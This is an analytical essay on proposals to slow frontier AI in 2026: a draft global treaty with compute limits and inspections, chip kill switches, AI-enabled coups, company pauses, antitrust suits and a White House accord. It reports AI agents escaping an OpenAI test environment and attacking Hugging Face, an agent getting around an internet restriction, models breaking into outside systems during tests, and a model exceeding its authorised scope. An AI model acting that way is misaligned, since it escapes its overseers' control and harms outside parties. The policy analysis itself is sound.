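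A US–China limit would probably do more to slow dangerous training than anything WAICO could adopt without the United States, because companies in those two countries build most of the leading models. Talks between two governments are also simpler than talks among 193. But other countries would have to accept a result they had no part in negotiating. Brazil and Indonesia have seats in WAICO and at the UN but not in the two-power talks. Britain and France have no seat in those talks either, despite their ties to the United States.

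The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in private. Other governments won some changes to the text but did not remove its basic inequality. Other countries have reason to fear a similar result from an American and Chinese agreement, which could set the same limit for both powers while making it harder for any third country to catch up. The two governments could at least open the incident channel to others. A French hospital under attack from an escaped AI system would need the same warning as a Chinese one, and neither power would lose its lead by giving it.

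## Draft treaties that would limit AI development everywhere

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents but did not limit what either may build. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had recommended such hotlines alongside their draft treaty of November 2025, as a small step towards a worldwide halt. They admit that governments do not yet want a treaty like this. The draft is still useful for thinking about equality, because it sets out who would have to stop, who would check that they had, and who could make exceptions.

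### What the draft demands

Article I forbids every party from building superintelligence or letting anyone under its authority build it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so later articles limit things that are easier to measure, such as the size of training runs. If a developer breaks these limits without permission, the parties must assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, whatever purpose it claims.

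The ceiling is 10²⁴ operations for training new models and 10²³ for further training of models that existed before the treaty. A developer that wants to use more than 10²² must first show inspectors its code and data, and may use only training methods on an approved list. If the operations needed for a given capability keep falling threefold a year, the same ceiling would allow more capable models each year. In November 2026, a developer using 10²⁴ operations could match what took 3×10²⁴ when the draft came out. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3×10²⁴ operations.

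Article VIII therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. The ban applies to everyone, but a country with few chips would lose one of its main ways to catch up, because it has the most to gain from methods that need fewer chips. The approved list also restrains the leader, because a company could not use a secret method in a large run without revealing it to inspectors.

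Each party would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and house it in a declared facility. The owners would keep their chips. A university with 20 H100s would have the same duty as a company with 200,000, although it might have to move its chips into someone else's building. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

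Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that this might weaken the agreement if others thought it unfair. The complaint would be reasonable, since the strongest military powers probably have the most such sites.

### Who decides, and who stays outside

The limits are much more equal than the power to enforce them. Any party can ask for a surprise inspection of another, but the Executive Council must approve it unanimously. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

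The Council could also amend the treaty without the approval of the other parties, who could only make recommendations. A technical body would collect declarations, chip registers and inspection results from every country and pass them all to the American and Chinese governments. Indonesia would have to tell both powers where its chips were, but the draft does not entitle it to the same information about theirs.

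Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by saying that it reflects who leads in AI and that fewer vetoes make it easier to change the rules quickly. Neither power would sign a treaty that the other could amend against its will. That explains why both need vetoes over amendments, but it is a weaker reason for letting each block inspections of itself, because the treaty depends on each being able to check the other. If one refused an inspection, the other would still have its own spies and satellites, and the refusal would itself arouse suspicion.

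Under the draft treaty, members would need permission to sell non-members any chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes smartphone processors as well as AI chips. Only members could carry out the AI work that the treaty allows under supervision. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, though the draft's commentary suggests ending that access if necessary. The draft has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's exemption for countries that meet the limits without joining.

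Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would object to its joining as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without becoming a party to the treaty, as it already does for nuclear material. It would then have a member's duties without even the right to recommend a change.

The draft permits "Protective Actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, whether or not their country has joined. These range from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, a country must first try milder measures such as sanctions. It may not use Protective Actions to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Under the draft, Brazil could take such action against the United States, but in practice only a few countries could use this power, and mostly against weaker ones.

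### One training run under the treaty

Take a general-purpose model that needs 5×10²³ operations, half the ceiling. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could train it in about six days.

| Developer | Who must approve the run | What happens if it goes ahead without approval |
|---|---|---|
| American company | American and Chinese inspectors | The US government must stop it, and the Council can punish the United States only if the United States agrees |
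| Chinese company | American and Chinese inspectors | The Chinese government must stop it, and the Council can punish China only if China agrees |
| Brazilian company, if Brazil has joined | American and Chinese inspectors | Brazil must stop it, and the Council can order Brazil to give up chips |
| Brazilian company, if Brazil has not joined | Nobody can approve it | Brazil may face sanctions, then sabotage or a military attack |

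The American and Chinese companies each need a rival government's permission, but either government can respond to an unfair refusal by refusing the other country's company. Brazil could not do this even if it joined the treaty. If it stayed out, the parties would have to assume the worst about its company, even if the company was only training a harmless translation model with chips it bought years earlier.

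If the model needed 2×10²⁴ operations instead, the treaty would forbid all four from training it. The technical body could make an exception for something it considered safe, such as medical technology, unless the United States or China objected, but an outsider could not apply for one.

### Non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three ways for governments to control powerful AI together. The first is non-proliferation, in which the countries that have the technology keep it, agree on how to use it and stop it from spreading. The second is a verified limit on what everyone may develop. The third is an international monopoly, in which only one organisation may do the most advanced work, as the American consultants of 1946 proposed for atomic energy. A fourth possible outcome, which needs no agreement, is that one country or company gets so far ahead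 that it dominates the rest.

The draft treaty mainly sets a verified limit. It treats outsiders much as a non-proliferation treaty would. One of its suggested conditions for lifting the limits is an internationally monitored global AI project, which could become a monopoly.

Non-proliferation has the best historical record of the three, but the authors doubt it would work as well for AI. Few people handle nuclear material, whereas billions may use AI, and software is easy to copy. Non-proliferation is also the least equal design, because those who already have the technology would keep it. A verified limit is more equal but needs intrusive inspections. A monopoly should need less inspection, for the same reason as in the atomic plan, but governments would have to give up more of their independence.

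Emery-Xu and colleagues also claim that great powers have never clearly held back from developing a powerful military technology unless they had a ready substitute. If they are right, an equal cap on frontier AI would be unprecedented. The ban on chemical weapons fits the claim, since the strongest countries had nuclear weapons. The Washington treaty fits less well, because the five navies largely stopped building battleships while aircraft carriers were still experimental. They did, however, keep older battleships and could still build cruisers.

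Nuclear treaties are a harder test because no other weapon can replace nuclear weapons. The START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than 4,000 warheads each, but each could still deploy 6,000, so neither had to give up nuclear weapons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted future missile defences as well as existing ones. The threat of retaliation was arguably a substitute for these defences. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted better defences.

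The claim is hard to test, because something can usually take over part of a weapon's job, so a historian can nearly always find a substitute afterwards, and because there have been few technologies to test it on. The cases support a narrower conclusion, that great powers find it easier to limit how much they have of a weapon than to do without it. The draft would require something in between, because governments would keep the AI models they already had. A hospital might find those models a good enough substitute for newer ones, but a general who expected the next model to win wars would not.

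### What inspectors could count and what they could miss

Verifying a limit depends on finding the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate how hard clusters of different sizes would be to find, and how long each would take to reach the ceiling, assuming fairly efficient use.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
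| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

A secret cluster of 100 chips could therefore break the limit in four months. According to the paper, smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even 100,000 would be enough for a thousand such clusters. But a run just above the limit would probably not be dangerous, because the limit was set low to leave a margin. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, would need about 3,200 H100s for a year. Hiding that many chips would be much harder, because they need a lot of electricity, cooling and staff. Large violations would therefore be difficult, provided nobody finds much more efficient methods.

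Such methods are hard to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. They also want countries to offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures might expose a large secret project, but a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could easily escape notice. The tracking would also burden thousands of scientists who had done nothing wrong.

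Inspectors must also know what registered chips are being used for. Training a model with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could fit cables that are fast enough to run models but too slow to train them. The draft permits the use of existing models partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence.

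That assumption already looks weaker. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that AI coding agents play a crucial role in AI engineering. If running a model can help design a better one, inspectors would have to look at what people ask it to do, which is far more intrusive than checking cables. Scher and colleagues warn that such inspection might become impossible as models improve. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measures of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments could therefore agree on how many chips each has and still disagree about who is ahead.

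Inspections could also reveal secrets. For a run above 10²² operations, the technical body may see all the training code and data and ask for copies of the model as it develops. The draft requires supervised access and forbids inspectors to take away storage devices, but an expert can remember a training method. The risk is greater for military uses. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that cyber weapons work only while they are secret. An inspector can count missiles without making them less useful, but a country that learns which software flaw its rival plans to exploit can fix it. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between verification and security in earlier arms control. It would affect the two leading powers most because they have the most to hide from each other.

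Devices built into chips might report how much computing a run used without revealing much else. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing versions that could withstand government tampering would take two to five years, and they knew of no significant progress since. Inspectors would have to work on site until such devices exist.

### How the treaty would end

Unlike a ban on nerve gas, a limit on AI would delay useful things as well as dangerous ones, so most proposals treat it as temporary. But Finke surveyed earlier treaties, including START, the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specifies what would have to happen for its purpose to be complete. They mainly set out how an unhappy member can leave. Without agreement on when the limit would end, a government might refuse to sign for fear of being stuck, or sign and then cheat once it decided that AI had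 become safe.

A good condition for lifting the limit should track the danger, and everyone should be able to tell when it has been met. These aims conflict. A fixed date is clear but has no connection with safety, and developers could spend the last year preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict. A rule that lifted the limit after several years without serious AI accidents would give anyone who wanted to keep the limit a reason to cause an accident.

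Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit in steps. The conditions would have to cover AI escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and serious harm to society. If the parties could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If an outsider started building one, the parties would have time to respond before it was finished.

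A different country might lead when the treaty ended than when it began. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones at the start. This lead could disappear during five years of limits if secret methods leaked or China built enough chip factories. The lead could also grow if American companies bought chips faster than Chinese ones and kept them for permitted uses until the limits ended. Each government would therefore decide whether to extend the treaty partly based on how well it expected to do in a new race.

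The rule for what happens if they disagree is therefore very important. The draft by Scher and colleagues would last until both powers agree to change it, so whichever is catching up could keep the limit in place. If a treaty instead expired after five years unless both renewed it, whichever was ready to race could let it lapse. If China expected its chip industry to catch up in eight years, for example, it would prefer the first rule and the United States the second. The Council's power to limit yearly chip production could reduce the problem, but only if both agreed on each country's share, which would be much like negotiating the 5:5:3 ratio again.

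### Keys to one another's chips

The draft requires a country to give twelve months' notice before leaving and to hand over or destroy its large AI clusters during that time. Having to give up the clusters would make leaving less attractive. A small country might be forced to comply, but it would be hard to force the United States or China to do so.

Some researchers therefore propose that signatories be able to disable one another's AI infrastructure. Scher and colleagues mention two versions. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut the centres down. Alternatively, new chips could stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their licences. If licences lasted a month and China left the treaty, the United States could refuse to renew them, and China's licensed chips would stop working within a month.

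If the United States and China could each turn off the other's chips, neither could race ahead, which would make them more equal than any voting rule could. Each would also have a new weapon. During a crisis over Taiwan, China could threaten to shut down the AI that American hospitals and banks relied on, and the United States could do the same to China. The risk of retaliation might deter both governments, but a hacker who stole the keys would have less to fear. The licences would also not restrict chips made secretly without the lock.

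Other countries would need keys too. If only the two powers held them, Brazil's data centres would depend on two foreign governments, and Brazil would have no control over theirs. But if fifty governments each held a key that could stop every chip, one hostile government could shut down the world's AI. Requiring, say, ten of the fifty to refuse before any chips stopped would be safer. Finke hopes for shared keys but assumes the treaty would have to work without them, in which case the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

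### Could a joint monopoly dominate?

The third design replaces this mutual suspicion with a common project. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a body that pooled the world's resources might get so far ahead that nobody would try to compete, so it would need less force to keep its monopoly. But the same lead would make the body very hard to resist if its leaders turned against the people they were supposed to serve. Finke points out that governments may not want to create a body so much more powerful than any one of them.

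*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power. Until now, a coup has needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could stop it if enough of them refused. AI that could do their jobs would remove this protection. Leaders might openly make the systems loyal to themselves, or an insider might secretly train them to obey one person. A few people with a monopoly on the most capable AI might also use it to plan, persuade and break into military networks. No coup of this kind has happened, so the argument depends on what future systems might be able to do.

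The draft treaty could create such a monopoly without the consent of most of its members, because the United States and China can amend it by themselves. They could approve a joint project above the ceiling while every other member stayed under it. A country that objected could leave only by giving up its large clusters.

Scher and colleagues answer the broader charge of authoritarianism by comparing their treaty with the race to build superintelligence. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A treaty that stopped anyone from building one would avoid this and leave time to design better institutions. This is a good reply as long as the ban lasts, but it doesn't show that the global project that might follow would be safe. A race might at least let several rivals check one another.

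Davidson and his co-authors suggest safeguards for a joint project. Its AI systems should refuse to help anyone take power illegally, and independent experts should search them for hidden loyalties. Several groups, rather than one, should have access to the strongest capabilities. The project could also spread its data centres across countries, as the atomic plan would have spread its plants.

If seven governments ran the project and all had to approve each new use, one could block a cancer treatment out of spite. If four votes were enough, those four governments could use the project against the other three. Requiring all seven votes for military uses and only four for medical ones would make sense, but someone would still have to decide whether a new virus model was medical or military.

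### Paying those who give up development

A country that agrees not to build frontier AI may be giving up a great deal, so it has reason to ask for a share of the benefits. The NPT promised its members peaceful nuclear technology for the same reason. Scher and colleagues say that security and access to AI infrastructure could encourage countries to join, and an early stage of their plan includes pooled resources for countries without their own AI programmes.

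The treaty text itself guarantees much less. Parties may normally buy AI chips from one another, but they need the consent of both the United States and China to buy the machines that make chips. The treaty gives no country the right to use another's models and creates no fund to help countries pay for chips. The right to buy would therefore help a rich country such as Japan more than Kenya, which could not afford most of what it would be allowed to buy.

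The treaty could instead require countries with large data centres to set aside some of their computing power for other countries. Epoch counts 20.2 million frontier chips, so a 2% share would be about 400,000, over a third of the number it attributes to China. Kenyan hospitals could use this share to run existing models. The usual worry that sharing AI spreads dangerous capabilities would matter less here, because the treaty already allows people to use those models.

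Such a promise would have to survive political disputes. The American order of June 2026 showed how quickly a government can cut off foreign users, and a country that had given up its own development would be even more exposed. It would help to keep some of the shared chips in the countries that use them, and to require a large majority of members to agree before suspending a country's share.

Countries that could soon have built frontier models would want more in return. The Montreal Protocol's fund could calculate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but nobody can say what a French or Indian superintelligence programme would have been worth. The two leading countries would give up the most, and the draft in effect compensates them with vetoes. France and India might ask for seats on the Council too. That would make the treaty fairer, but it would also let two more governments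 block an inspection.

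## Companies that would slow down only if their rivals do

No government has accepted a cap on AI training, so for now the companies decide how fast to build. They face much the same problem as the two racing states in the earlier example. Several say everyone should slow down, but a company that does so alone could lose customers and its lead while its rivals build the dangerous system anyway.

### Anthropic's change of pledge

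Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy matched levels of AI capability to the safeguards each would need, and that the company promised to pause if it could not have the safeguards ready in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", which applied regardless of what other companies were doing.

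Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

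If Anthropic stopped and nobody else did, dangerous models would still arrive, and a company that worried about them would have less influence over how others built them. But the old pledge mattered most when competition was fierce, because a company with no close rival can pause without falling behind. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some critics concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. That goes too far, since Anthropic did pause some work later in the year, but the company had shown that it could cancel a promise when keeping it became burdensome.

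The new condition also fails in a close race, where no company has a significant lead. If three companies are within a month of one another and all adopt it, none of them has to pause, even if all three think their next model is dangerous. A promise to stop if the other two stop would work better, but each company would need to know that the others had stopped.

### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the signatories asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems help develop better ones, through international coordination. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally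 slow" development. IFP itself recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify compliance.

That same month, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, describes this as the first verifiable case of a major AI company losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

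Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The other was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he said was starting to happen across the industry. He did not want to halt training. His essay of 12 September proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
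- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with attention to how anyone could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without such evaluators, rivals could not tell whether a company was keeping its promise to slow down.

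The heads of the other leading companies replied quickly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) wrote "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly that day. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, saying companies should police themselves without needing anyone's permission or forming a cartel, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an account hostile to Amodei's plan.

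Musk later qualified his support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Unlike a slowdown in research, this would let a company go on using its best model to build a better one while hospitals, banks and smaller developers had only an older version. The public would be safer from misuse, but the company could still lose control of its AI, and its advantage over everyone outside would grow.

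### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the August pauses. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause came after an agent got around a restriction on internet access. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) covers Anthropic's November measures.

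| Company | Announced | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | August | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | September | Other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
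| Anthropic | November | Pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic | November | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI's September pause was probably the broadest, because it covered running the models as well as training them. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

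There is little sign that rivals followed. Anthropic paused in August, soon after OpenAI did, but it had its own reasons, because its models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI announced a new model minutes later. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, but Zuckerberg cited the delay to show that companies could act responsibly without an industry-wide slowdown.

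Rivals were much more willing to copy the promise to let in evaluators, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up six weeks of training. Even that promise has been hard to keep in full. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Governments have resisted weapons inspectors for a similar reason.

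### Who would pay for a slowdown?

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. For the speed limit, he wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety research.

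Critics accused him of trying to hold back his competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then use them to shut others out. Others suggested that Anthropic was behind schedule and wanted the law to make its rivals wait. The first charge assumes Anthropic is ahead and the second that it is behind, but a common rule could help a company in either position.

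The rule's effect depends heavily on whom it covers. Suppose company A finishes a model on 1 January and company B finishes an equally good one on 1 April.

| Rule | When A can use its model for research | When B can use its model for research | A's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 1 January | 1 April | 3 months |
| A alone waits 90 days | 1 April | 1 April | None |
| Both wait 90 days | 1 April | 30 June | 3 months |
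| Only a model better than all earlier ones waits | 1 April | 1 April | None |

Company A loses its whole lead if it waits alone, but keeps it if the law makes both companies wait. The suspicion has some basis, since an equal wait would protect whoever was first. The last rule would instead let followers catch up. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If Congress used those words and measured the frontier across the whole industry, Company B's model would be exempt because it only matched A's. Both companies would have to wait if each were compared with its own earlier models.

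The other requirements might hurt smaller companies. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. A law could avoid this by covering only the largest training runs. That would weaken Le Pogam's complaint, though a small company would have to pay the full cost just as it began to challenge the leaders.

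Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He has said that it probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos models. If so, Anthropic made a sacrifice before asking anyone else to. But the evidence comes mostly from the company itself, and its latest sacrifices are hard to judge. In late October, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus for investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei presented the delay as part of pacing only after the company had sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public.

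The two descriptions are compatible, because Amodei wants companies to use some of the time to improve security. An outsider still cannot tell a deliberate delay from a late project. Embedded evaluators could, if they saw records showing that the chips and data were ready in November and that managers chose to wait. They would need better access than METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, had for a study that month. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Freedom Bunker reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

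It would also help to know whether Anthropic would back the same rules if it fell behind, and whether it would accept a stricter limit that bound everyone. thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Only the first objection would disappear if China stopped too.

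Critics on the safety side complain that Anthropic is giving up too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers its 14-day wait absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would bring AI to a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to twelve weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between twelve and eighteen months, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals probably overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step.

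### Why competitors cannot simply agree

The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two AI companies that agreed to train more slowly could look much like two oil companies that agreed to pump less. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat such a deal as a restriction on output or innovation. A law on cooperative research offers only partial protection, so the firm recommends involving the government and perhaps asking Congress for an exemption.

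The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of other subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes the July letter and the supportive replies to Amodei on the day he published the essay.

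These replies are weak evidence of a deal. Altman agreed with an opinion and promised to admit evaluators, but none of the replies set a speed or a date. A court might disagree, but an understanding this vague would hardly slow anyone down.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. The law therefore leaves each company free to slow down alone and lose its lead, but makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down together so that they all keep their places. Amodei wants the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to enable them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. He is right about evaluators, because each company can invite them separately, but a joint speed limit would require the companies to make the kind of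 agreement that carries legal risk.

An exemption would carry its own risks. Companies allowed to discuss how long to wait before using a new model might also discuss when to release it and what to charge. The largest ones could agree on a standard that suited them without giving smaller developers a say. An exemption could reduce these risks by covering only safety tests and waiting periods, and by requiring the companies to publish their agreements.

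A law like the one Amodei outlined in November would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law are not making a deal with one another. It might even satisfy the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, who says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

### What the White House Accord binds

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

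The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company that ignored it might embarrass itself and the president, but no court could fine it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. One company could therefore hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both could say they had complied.

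None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train or requires it to pause. This helps explain why Zuckerberg, who had rejected a joint slowdown, called the accord a "significant positive step". The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to work toward a speed limit, but a president's signature does not exempt the meetings from the Sherman Act. The text adds only that it "may make sense" to put the steps into law as the technology develops.

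The accord treats its six signatories alike, which is easier because it requires little of them. It extends part of Amodei's first step to companies that had not volunteered for it, including Meta. But an auditor who checks whether a company's own controls work is different from an evaluator who watches its training every day.

### A slowdown for American companies only

Trump has shown little interest in a slowdown. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", and said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". His adviser David Sacks argued that if Amodei really believed frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. VOA reports that in November Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.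 She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* and now Meta's chief AI officer, who warned that people might lose control of systems far more capable than themselves.

Chinese state media treated Amodei's September proposal as a reaction to Chinese competition. China Daily called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The criticism has some force because the plan would not treat countries equally. Amodei wants American companies to wait under the same law, but he also wants the United States to keep its chip controls on China, and in November he backed three bills intended to restrain Chinese AI development.

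He has reason to combine the two, since he estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If there are six more generations, as Häggström assumes, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each could erase that lead if the Chinese companies kept their pace. Tighter chip controls might slow the Chinese companies enough to prevent this. But they would also make it harder to persuade China to adopt the same wait, because it would be slowing down while its rival was still trying to keep it behind.

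A waiting period that bound both countries would preserve the American lead without new restrictions on chips, just as it preserved company A's head start. China might dislike that too, though it would face the same rule. The larger obstacle would be checking compliance, because a company can use a new model for research without releasing it or telling anyone. Evaluators would have to watch how DeepSeek and Anthropic used their newest models day to day, and American companies have not yet given that much access even to evaluators they chose.
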